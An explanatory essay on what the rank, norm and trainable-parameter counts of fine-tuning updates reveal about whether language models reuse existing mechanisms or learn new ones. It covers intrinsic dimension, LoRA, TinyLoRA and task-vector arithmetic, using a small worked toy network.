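# What the size and shape of fine-tuning updates say about whether language models learn new mechanisms

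## What is the difference between reweighting and a new mechanism, and why look at the weights?

Fine-tuning is a second round of training for a language model. In the first round, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The result is called the base model. Fine-tuning continues adjusting the base model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, using a much smaller dataset. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do better at mathematics.

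Anyone who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see how much fine-tuning changed them. The change is often small or simple in form. Many researchers take this as a hint that fine-tuning mostly adjusts how strongly a model uses computations it already has, and seldom builds new ones. The strength of this evidence depends on what "small" means and what counts as a new computation.

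### Weights and updates

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Even small models contain many of these matrices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured 168 of them in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion weights.

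The update ΔW to a weight matrix W is the matrix's fine-tuned value minus its value in the base model. The fine-tuned layer computes Wx + ΔWx, so the update acts like a second matrix that takes the same input and adds its output to that of the original. The model's task vector is the updates to all its matrices, joined into one long vector.

Two kinds of training produce most of the updates that researchers study. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people supply example answers, and training raises the probability of every token in them by minimising −Σ log π(yₜ), where π(yₜ) is the probability the model assigns to token t of the example, given the prompt and earlier tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and training raises the log-probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to that reward. SFT can therefore push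 a model towards answers it would almost never have given, whereas RL trains only on answers the model itself generates.

### What "small" can mean

One way to measure an update is to count the values training could set. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained a short list of values and used a fixed random projection to spread them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension, or d90, is the length of the shortest list that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the short list must reach 76.5%.

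Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and adds something along one direction in the output, with a strength called its singular value. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes W and trains only a low-rank update, written as the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. GPT-3's attention matrices have 12,288 rows and columns, so a full update to one matrix has about 151 million free values, while a rank-one update has 24,576.

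Strictly speaking, real updates nearly always have full rank, because training changes the weights at least slightly in every direction. Softer measures of rank are more informative, but they can give conflicting results. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one, so it is low when a few directions dominate. For one SFT update, Altaf found that 97% of the singular values were at least a hundredth as large as the largest, which looks like a diffuse change. But the stable rank of the same update was 10% of its maximum, compared with 44% for random noise. Both figures are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a very large number of weak ones.

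Relative size is the norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the original weights. Altaf found relative sizes between 1% and 13% in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Sparsity is the share of weights that an update leaves unchanged.

These properties are independent, and arguments about fine-tuning go wrong when they confuse them. Changing every diagonal entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and nothing else leaves 99.9% of the weights as they were, yet the update has full rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that RL updates are sparse but not low-rank. Adding 0.001 to every entry of the matrix changes all the weights, but that update has rank one.

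Training only a few numbers can still change many weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 values but had groups of weight matrices share them, so a single value alters a great many weights. An update can also be dense but have a small norm. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found only 2 of 339 weight arrays identical, while the update's relative size stayed below 5% in six of the eight model families studied. A lower-rank update can even have a larger norm than a higher-rank one. In one GPT-3 matrix that Hu and colleagues examined, the rank-4 update had a norm equal to 11% of the weights' norm, compared with 6% for the rank-64 update.

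### Mechanisms, old and new

A mechanism is a computation inside the model that produces some behaviour. Reweighting changes how strongly, or when, a model uses a mechanism it already has. A new mechanism is a computation that no part of the base model carried out. The components and connections that carry out a mechanism are called a circuit. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, examines whether models use the same circuit to keep track of entities in a text before and after fine-tuning. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?* makes the same distinction for abilities, between fine-tuning that yields "entirely novel capabilities" and fine-tuning that modulates existing ones.

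A network small enough to check by hand makes the difference concrete. (It is an invention for illustration and comes from no paper.) It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and three hidden units:

h1 = relu(x1), h2 = relu(x2), h3 = relu(0·x1 + 0·x2 − 1) = 0

The output is y = h1 + 0.1·h2 + h3. The network detects both x1 and x2 but makes little use of x2, and its third unit never switches on.

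Update A raises the output weight on h2 from 0.1 to 1.5. Update B leaves the output weights alone and changes the input weights of h3 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so that h3 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1). h3 now outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x1, x2 | y in the base network | y after update A | y after update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
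| 1, 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Update A is reweighting, because the network already computed h2 and the update only gives it more weight. The two inputs still contribute separately, so the last row is the sum of the two rows above it. After update B, the last row is 2.1, which is more than 1 + 0.1. The network now has an AND detector, which no change to the output weights could have produced while h3 was inactive.

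Someone who saw only the rank and norm of each update could not tell which network had gained a new computation. Both updates have rank one, and their norms are nearly equal, at 1.4 for A and √2 (about 1.41) for B. Each update is about as large as the matrix it changes. A changes one weight and B changes two, but a single trained number would be enough for B as well, because both of its weights rise by the same amount.

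The toy example leaves out how training finds an update. Gradient descent would never reach update B from this starting point, because h3 is below its threshold, where a small change to its input weights doesn't affect the output and so produces no gradient. Update A improves performance from the first step if the task rewards attention to x2. Real networks are far less rigid, because their functions are smoother and they have a great many units, some of them close to switching on. Still, training may well favour reweighting because it is easier to reach, and that would be a reason, independent of the update's size, to expect reuse.

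### From a small update to old computation

The inference that runs through this literature has three steps:

1. The update is small, in one of the senses above.
2. A small update leaves little room to write new computation into the weights.
3. So the gain in performance comes mostly from computation that the base model already contained.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the case for that step varies with the measure. If training chose 13 numbers of 16 bits each, it picked one model from a set of at most 2²⁰⁸, which the base model and the fixed projection determined in advance. A description that short cannot contain a long new program. Aghajanyan and colleagues reason similarly when they interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task, given the pretrained model. Rank limits how many input directions an update can respond to. A rank-one update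 responds to only one, which is enough for one simple detector per matrix. Norm limits how far an update can shift a layer's output for an input of a given length.

However, these limits still leave room for new mechanisms. If the third unit of the toy network were in a layer with 10,000 others, each with input weights of norm 1, update B would be 1.4% of the layer's norm, well within the range Altaf measured in released models. A network with 168 matrices can also have a rank-one change in each, and later layers can build on what earlier ones detect.

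Hu and colleagues concluded early on that a low-rank update "potentially" amplifies features "learned but not emphasized in the general pre-training model". They compared a rank-4 update with the GPT-3 matrix it modified and found that the matrix already had a faint component along the update's directions, about sixteen times as large as random directions would give. The update was about twenty times stronger than that component. But the component is only 0.5% of the matrix's norm, so it is debatable whether a twentyfold boost still counts as amplifying an existing feature. Hu and colleagues also did not expect a small rank to suffice for a task in a language absent from pretraining, and they called the mechanism behind fine-tuning "far from clear".

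In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue more definitely that RL gradients do not introduce entirely new directions and instead "reinforce signals already present during pretraining and instruction tuning". They reason that because the model learns from its own answers, it stays close to where it began, so its updates are sparse and low-rank. This is an argument that reuse leads to small updates, so concluding from small updates that the model reused existing signals requires the further assumption that nothing else would have made the updates small.

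Morris and colleagues offer the idea more tentatively. Their 13 values raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. "One theory" they give is that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The LessWrong post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* says it is "often speculated" that much fine-tuning amplifies or suppresses what is already there. The post tries out a form of training that can only rescale existing components, so it cannot create new circuits. LoRA adds matrices of its own, so it does not rule out new circuits.

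Altaf rejects one version of the inference. Wu and colleagues had argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weight matrices, a soft count of the directions they use. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. The noise moved the effective rank by about 0.5%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update moved the effective rank by 0.13% and produced an instruction-tuned model that scores 64.5%. Altaf concludes that "this measurement cannot decide the question", so post-training could still be superficial. The experiment also weakens the intuition behind step 2, since a change of that size was large enough to wreck the model. It does so only partly, because breaking a computation is much easier than building one.

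Some of the evidence from the weights is mixed. *GRRR* (2026) finds that post-training mainly redistributes energy among directions, which fits reweighting. It also finds that post-training adds components outside the frame of the original weights.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Behaviour alone would not show whether fine-tuning reweighted existing mechanisms or built a new one. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model flatter its users less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that training might have removed the mechanism behind the flattery, built a competing one, or rotated the representation that supports it. It might also have steered the model away from the states in which the mechanism is active, or weakened the link from those states to the output. Tracing the circuit before and after fine-tuning is the direct test, but it is slow and has to be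 done separately for each behaviour. Weight measurements are attractive mainly because subtracting two sets of weights takes minutes and covers the whole model.

The subtraction gives probabilistic evidence. A small update supports reweighting only to the extent that reweighting is more likely to produce one than building a new mechanism is. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and 90% of reweighting runs would give a small update. If 30% of runs that build a new mechanism would also give one, then seeing a small update raises the probability of reweighting to 75%. If that 30% were 80% instead, the probability would rise only to 53%, and the measurement would add little.

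There is reason to think the second figure is high. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* observes that post-training data may amount to a gigabit or a megabit, compared with something like a terabit of weights, so we should expect updates to contain little information whatever the model learns. Cai and colleagues themselves list practices that keep RL updates small, such as clipping gradients and penalizing drift from the starting model. These would limit an update that builds a new mechanism as much as one that adjusts an old one. Concentration in a few directions is no more reliable a sign than small size. When Altaf fine-tuned two models on text with scrambled word order, which teaches little beyond word frequencies, the updates were the most concentrated of all the runs.

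## How few trained numbers does fine-tuning need?

Counting the values that training has to set is the most literal way to ask how much fine-tuning adds to a model. Aghajanyan and colleagues did this by writing the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of D base-model weights, z is the list of d trained values, and P is the fixed random projection, with D rows and d columns. Training can therefore change the weights along only d directions. It starts from z = 0, which gives the base model.

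To find d90, they trained each model on each task 100 times, with d ranging from 10 to 10,000, and tried four learning rates each time. They also tested a layer-wise version, which multiplies the change in each layer by a trained factor. With m layers, m of the d values serve as these factors and the other d − m go through the projection. Training can then put most of the change into the layers where it helps.

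The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained to fill in missing words. In one task, MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions, with about 363,000 examples.

| Model | MRPC, layer-wise | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-wise | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
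| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, but training 207 values, which fit in less than a kilobyte, was enough to fine-tune it for MRPC. Those values also had to set the randomly initialized classifier on top of the model. The true minimum is probably lower, because the values adjusted the model along random directions, which are unlikely to be the best ones.

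### How much the 90% threshold asks

The threshold is 90% of the full score, which is easier to reach than 90% of the improvement. About 68% of the pairs in MRPC's validation set are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 68%. Hu and colleagues list 90.9% as the score of a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, and 90% of that is 81.8%. Training the 207 values therefore had to raise the score by about 14 points over always answering "yes", which is 60% of the roughly 23 points that full fine-tuning gains.

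The threshold is stricter on tasks where guessing scores low. With ten equally common classes, guessing scores 10%, so a model at 90% of a perfect score has made almost nine-tenths of the possible gain over guessing. This makes d90 values hard to compare across tasks. The figure of 207 is best read as how many trained numbers it takes to get a decent paraphrase detector, though one noticeably worse than the best.

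### Networks that start from random weights

A more serious objection comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method and applied it to networks with random starting weights. A network with 199,210 weights learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, and reached 90% of the normal score with about 750 trained values. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, needed about 290.

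These networks started from random weights, so they had no learned computation for training to reuse. A low intrinsic dimension therefore can't show by itself that fine-tuning reuses old computation. Training may partly select random features that happen to be useful, but counting that as reuse would mean counting nearly all learning as reuse.

An example from Li and colleagues shows where the low number comes from. It has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without breaking any of them. A random ten-dimensional slice through the weight space will almost surely contain a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

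*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. This definition depends on the size and shape of the solution set and does not measure prior learning. It is too strict for practical use because it assigns the maximum possible dimension to any bounded solution set, so measurements need some tolerance, such as the 90% threshold.

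The better evidence for reuse is that d90 falls as pretraining continues. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps, saved it every 10,000 steps, and measured the layer-wise d90 of each saved model on six tasks. The d90 fell steadily, although pretraining never used the data from those tasks. Easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had lower values throughout than ANLI, a set of inference problems written to fool models.

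A falling threshold can't explain this, because Aghajanyan and colleagues recomputed the full fine-tuning score for each saved model, so the threshold rose as the model improved. If anything, the low thresholds make the early models look better than they should. A model that reaches only 72% on MRPC after full fine-tuning would have a threshold of 65%, which is below the score for always guessing the more common answer.

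Pretrained models also differ from random networks in how d90 changes with model size. Li and colleagues varied the depth and width of their digit classifiers, and d90 changed by a factor of only 1.33 even though the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger pretrained language models tend to need fewer values, but this comparison is less controlled because it mixes model families with different pretraining methods.

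Fine-tuning needs more trained numbers when the base model is damaged. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned randomly chosen rows or columns of the weight matrices and froze everything else. A single row or column per matrix was often enough, though their method moves to a new one every 500 steps. They needed more rows or columns per matrix when they pruned the base model heavily or moved to an unfamiliar domain.

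Together these results are good evidence that what a model learned in pretraining reduces the number of values fine-tuning has to set. They don't show how the model reuses what it learned. A model with good features for grammar and word meaning could need few values because it already detects paraphrases, or because those features make a new paraphrase detector easy to build.

### What LoRA amplifies

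Hu and colleagues guessed from fine-tuning's low intrinsic dimension that the update to each weight matrix might have low rank. LoRA replaces the matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. A starts random and B starts at zero, so training begins from the base model. For a square matrix of width d, the update has 2dr trained values. A rank-1 update to the query and value matrices in all 96 layers of GPT-3 has 4.7 million trained values, compared with the model's 175 billion weights.

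(Queries help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and values carry the information it takes from them.)

Hu and colleagues tested ranks from 1 to 64 on WikiSQL, where the model writes a database query that answers a question, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Matrices trained | Task | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
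| Query and value | WikiSQL | 73.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| Query and value | MultiNLI | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Query only | WikiSQL | 68.8% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% and 89.5%, so rank 1 was enough. Choosing the right matrices mattered more than rank: training only the query matrices at rank 64 took 151 million numbers and still did worse on WikiSQL than training the query and value matrices at rank 1. Different runs agreed mainly on their strongest direction. Hu and colleagues suspect that most of the other directions hold noise from training.

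Fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially. Without it, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI with six worked examples in its prompt, where random guessing gives about 33%. Either a rank-one update to each matrix can create much of the ability to do the task, or the model already had that ability and the prompt failed to bring it out.

Hu and colleagues' evidence for amplification comes from the query matrix in layer 48, which has a norm of 61.95. A rank-4 update reads from four input directions and writes to four output directions. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the base matrix already connected those inputs to those outputs, then repeated the measurement for random directions and for the base matrix's strongest directions.

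| Norm | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base matrix in the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Base matrix in random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Base matrix in its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| The update itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |

The random figure is as expected, because four random directions on each side capture 4/12,288 of the norm, and 61.95 × 4/12,288 = 0.02. The amplification factor is the update's norm divided by the base matrix's norm in the same directions, 6.91/0.32, or about 21.5.

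The 0.32 is well above chance, but it is only 1.5% of the matrix's value along its own top four directions. After fine-tuning, nearly all of the signal along the update's directions comes from the update. The result is therefore equally consistent with fine-tuning amplifying existing features and with it using directions that were almost absent.

A large amplification factor is also weak evidence of amplification, because the factor grows as the original component shrinks. If the base matrix had held only the chance amount, 0.02, the factor would have been about 340, even though there was nothing meaningful to amplify. The evidence for reuse is that the base matrix held 0.32 instead. At rank 64 the factor drops to 1.9, although the model performs about as well.

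The measurement covers how strongly the matrix connects particular inputs to particular outputs, so a low value doesn't mean that the model lacks the input feature. The matrix might respond strongly to that feature but send the result to a different output. An update can therefore reuse old features and still create a new computation, as update B did in the toy network.

### Thirteen values

Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained values much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It takes the two strongest input and output directions of each weight matrix and trains only how the matrix mixes them. A two-by-two matrix describes the mixing. To build it, they multiply fixed random matrices by trained values and add the results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13 trained values control 196 matrices, so about 15 matrices share each value.

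Such an update can only recombine directions that already dominate the base matrix, so it can't add an input direction that previously had little effect on the output. Hu and colleagues' updates, by contrast, lay mostly outside the dominant directions, and unrestricted RL updates tend to as well. Since such different updates all improve performance, the particular directions may matter less than one would think. This fits the idea that good solutions are numerous enough for many small subsets of the possible updates to contain one.

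With 13 trained values, RL reached 91% on GSM8K and SFT reached 83%. With 120 values, RL reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. The size of the gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give two starting scores for the same model. Their text uses 76%, but their table of results on several benchmarks gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. RL with 13 values gained 15 points if the starting score was 76%, but under 4 if it was 88.2%, which comes from a different training set-up.

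On six benchmarks of harder mathematics problems, the model averages 40.3% before fine-tuning, 50.1% with 13 trained values, and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 values therefore achieves about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 values achieves 87%.

The objection from random networks is much weaker for the 13 trained values. The digit classifier's 750 values take up 24,000 bits at ordinary precision, enough to hold a fair amount of new computation. The 13 values take up only 208 bits, far too few to teach a random network English, so nearly all of the ability must come from the base model. Even so, those bits could switch on a useful combination of existing parts that the base model never used together.

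Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of adapter on ten models from four families, but replaced gradient descent with a search that tries a setting, scores the resulting model, and uses the scores so far to choose the next setting. With one to four values, this matched or beat RL. On average over the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search needed about 2,000 generated answers to pass the accuracy that RL reached after 101,000, when both gave their single most likely answer. Better versions of these models evidently lie close to the base model, along a handful of untrained directions, so the improvement looks more like adjusting existing mechanisms than learning new ones.

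The number of trained values needed depends heavily on the base model, as one would expect if the adapter mostly draws out existing abilities. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many trained values as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of its gain may reflect familiarity with the test more than general skill at mathematics.

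Tiny adapters also work outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained teacher models with ordinary LoRA and RL, then trained TinyLoRA students to imitate them. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. As with d90, these are shares of the final score, so the students may have kept a smaller share of the improvement. In mathematics, training the tiny adapter directly with RL earned lower rewards than imitation did. A small update may therefore be enough to store a solution even when finding it takes more trained numbers.

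### Where small adapters run out

The gap between RL and SFT can be explained without reuse. Morris and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. SFT instead trains the model to reproduce every token of the example answers, including wording irrelevant to getting the right result. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

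Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar pattern at ordinary LoRA sizes. Rank 1 can match full fine-tuning in RL, but in supervised training LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. Training on a new language, which Hu and colleagues named as an exception that calls for high rank, would presumably involve such a dataset.

Low rank also changes the form of the solution. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. In LoRA models, some of the strongest vectors, which they call intruder dimensions, closely resembled none of the originals. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions among the ten strongest vectors of each matrix, and a LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

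The evidence suggests that intruder dimensions are not new mechanisms. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the task fell by only 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language modelling shrank by a third. The new skill evidently did not depend on the full strength of these intruders, though they may still have contributed to it in weaker form.

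An unfamiliar singular vector also does not have to represent an unfamiliar feature. An equal mixture of 1,000 of the original vectors would have a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with each of them, so it would count as an intruder even though it is made entirely of original vectors.

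## Why can fine-tuning updates be added and subtracted?

Another way to find out what an update does is to apply it in ways that training never did. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, computed the task vector τ = θ_ft − θ₀, the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and built new models of the form

θ = θ₀ + λτ

The scaling factor λ sets how much of the update to apply, and they chose it using held-out data. At λ = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model. They tried three operations, none of which needs further training:

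- Negation subtracts a task vector from the base model to weaken an ability or habit.
- Addition sums the vectors of several tasks to get one model that can do them all.
- Analogy combines three task vectors to stand in for a fourth. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should work for D.

### What subtraction removes

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores, which made it more toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. They used an automatic classifier to measure the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each model. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

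| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Base minus the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Base plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Perplexity stayed low partly by design, because λ was set to the largest value that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's. The random vector is the important control because it shows that an arbitrary change of the same size does not affect toxicity.

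This is the best evidence for reweighting that comes from the weights alone. Subtracting the task vector can make the base model less toxic only if the vector acts on a computation that the base model already uses to produce toxic text. Similarly, in the toy network from the first section, subtracting about 7% of update A removes the network's weak use of x2, but subtracting update B, which built the AND detector, changes nothing because h3 becomes relu(−x1 − x2 − 1), which is always zero.

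Ilharco and colleagues found a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They subtracted task vectors for eight image classification tasks, one at a time. In the largest version, ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the target task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy as much but reduced average target accuracy only to 60.9%.

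On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that could no longer tell digits apart would score about 10%, so the edited model must still have information about which digit it is shown and use it to pick a wrong answer. At least in this case, subtraction reversed how the model used an ability without deleting it. Subtracting all of update A does the same to the toy network, which still detects x2 but now counts it negatively.

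Subtracting an update can't show that the update only reweights existing mechanisms. An update might strengthen an old mechanism and also build a new one, and subtracting that update would still weaken the old one. Subtraction tends to work less well where fine-tuning improved accuracy less. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that the task vector points less clearly towards the task in those cases.

### Why addition is weaker evidence

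When the vectors for two CLIP tasks were added, the resulting model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%. As with d90, these percentages are shares of the final score, so they include the accuracy of the base model, which already does fairly well. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task experiment, and adding the vectors raised ViT-L/14's average accuracy from 64.4% to 85.1%. Separately fine-tuned models average about 94%, so the sum achieved roughly 70% of the possible gain.

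Addition would also work if each update built a new mechanism, as long as the mechanisms didn't interfere. If the toy network had a fourth unit that was inactive, one update could turn h3 into a detector and another could turn the fourth unit into one. Adding the two updates would produce both detectors.

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks are nearly orthogonal, and they speculate that this is why the tasks interfere so little. But two random directions in a space of D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√D, or 0.0001 for a model with 100 million weights, so we'd expect unrelated updates to be nearly orthogonal whatever they do. However, the vectors for digit-reading tasks resemble one another, as do those for two satellite-image tasks. Fine-tuning on related tasks evidently changes some of the same weights, either by adjusting shared features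 or by building similar detectors from them.

The analogy experiments used T5, a text model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. To get a vector for Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data, Ilharco and colleagues computed

τ(Yelp sentiment) = τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The last two vectors came from training on unlabelled reviews. For T5-small, accuracy on Yelp was 88.6% after fine-tuning on Amazon labels, 89.9% with the analogy, and 91.1% after fine-tuning on Yelp labels. For T5-large, the three figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%. So the part of the update used to judge sentiment is partly separable from the part used to adapt to a website's style. But the gains are small, and a sentiment detector learned during fine-tuning could transfer between websites just as an existing one could.

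### If a model were linear in its weights

There is a simple theory that would explain all three operations. For a small enough update, calculus gives the approximation

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here f(x; θ) is the output for input x, and the gradient ∇f measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The gradient depends only on the base model and the input, so its entries act as fixed features, and the entries of τ are their coefficients. If the formula were exact, fine-tuning would only reweight these features. Subtracting an update would reverse its effect exactly, and the effects of several updates would add up.

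In the toy network, the formula is exact for update A. It predicts no change for update B, whose initial gradient is zero.

However, features in this sense are much broader than mechanisms, because every weight has one, whether or not the base model makes any real use of it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the linear approximation of a randomly initialized image model, and its average accuracy rose from 5.3% to 27.8%, although the network had no learned mechanisms to reuse. Even perfectly linear fine-tuning could therefore produce a computation that no circuit in the base model performed.

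The linear theory predicts that averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models has the same effect as averaging their outputs. Ilharco and colleagues provided early evidence for this when they found a correlation of 0.99 between the accuracies of the two kinds of average. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the theory more directly by putting the task vectors of ordinary CLIP models into the linear formula.

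| Average accuracy on the target tasks | ViT-B/32 (smaller) | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Eight vectors added, ordinary model | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Eight vectors added, linear formula | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| One vector subtracted, ordinary model | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| One vector subtracted, linear formula | 14.8% | 12.1% |

The linear formula reproduces only 38% of the gain from addition in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one, so task arithmetic in these models also depends on nonlinear effects. The rest of the gain could still come from old mechanisms. If fine-tuning doubles the strength of two successive steps in an old mechanism, the output quadruples, but the linear formula predicts that it triples.

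Subtraction works better under the linear formula. The part of the update that acts through the base model's gradients is evidently enough to suppress an ability, which fits the reweighting account of subtraction.

The theory may hold better for language models, which are usually larger. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites earlier experiments as support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the base weights. The penalty induces the linear behaviour, so this is weaker evidence about fine-tuning without the penalty.

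### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs something other than linearity, which they call weight disentanglement. A model has this property for a set of tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

where each α is a scaling factor and each g_t is zero for every input that doesn't belong to task t. The term g₀ is the base model's behaviour on inputs that belong to none of the tasks. In other words, each task vector affects the output only on its own task's inputs.

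To measure how close a model comes to this, they apply one task vector and count how many predictions on that task's inputs change when they add a second. They then repeat this with the tasks swapped. In CLIP, few predictions change when both vectors are scaled by small factors, but many do when the factors exceed 1.

Disentanglement specifies which inputs an update affects, but not how it produces those effects. The functions g_t can be nonlinear, and a new detector that responds only to traffic signs would satisfy the definition.

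Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested addition without pretraining by fine-tuning randomly initialized image models on each of the eight tasks and adding the resulting vectors. The smaller model averaged 48.5% on the tasks when trained on each separately, but only 5.5% after addition, about the same as before training. Low intrinsic dimension also appears in networks that start from random weights, so the success of addition in pretrained models is better evidence of what pretraining contributes.

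The size of the updates doesn't explain why addition fails for random networks, even if these networks have to move further from their starting point. Addition also failed for their linear approximations, where the smaller model fell from 27.8% to 3.8%. In a linear model, the effects of two updates add up however large the updates are. The failure must come from each update also changing the output on the other tasks' inputs.

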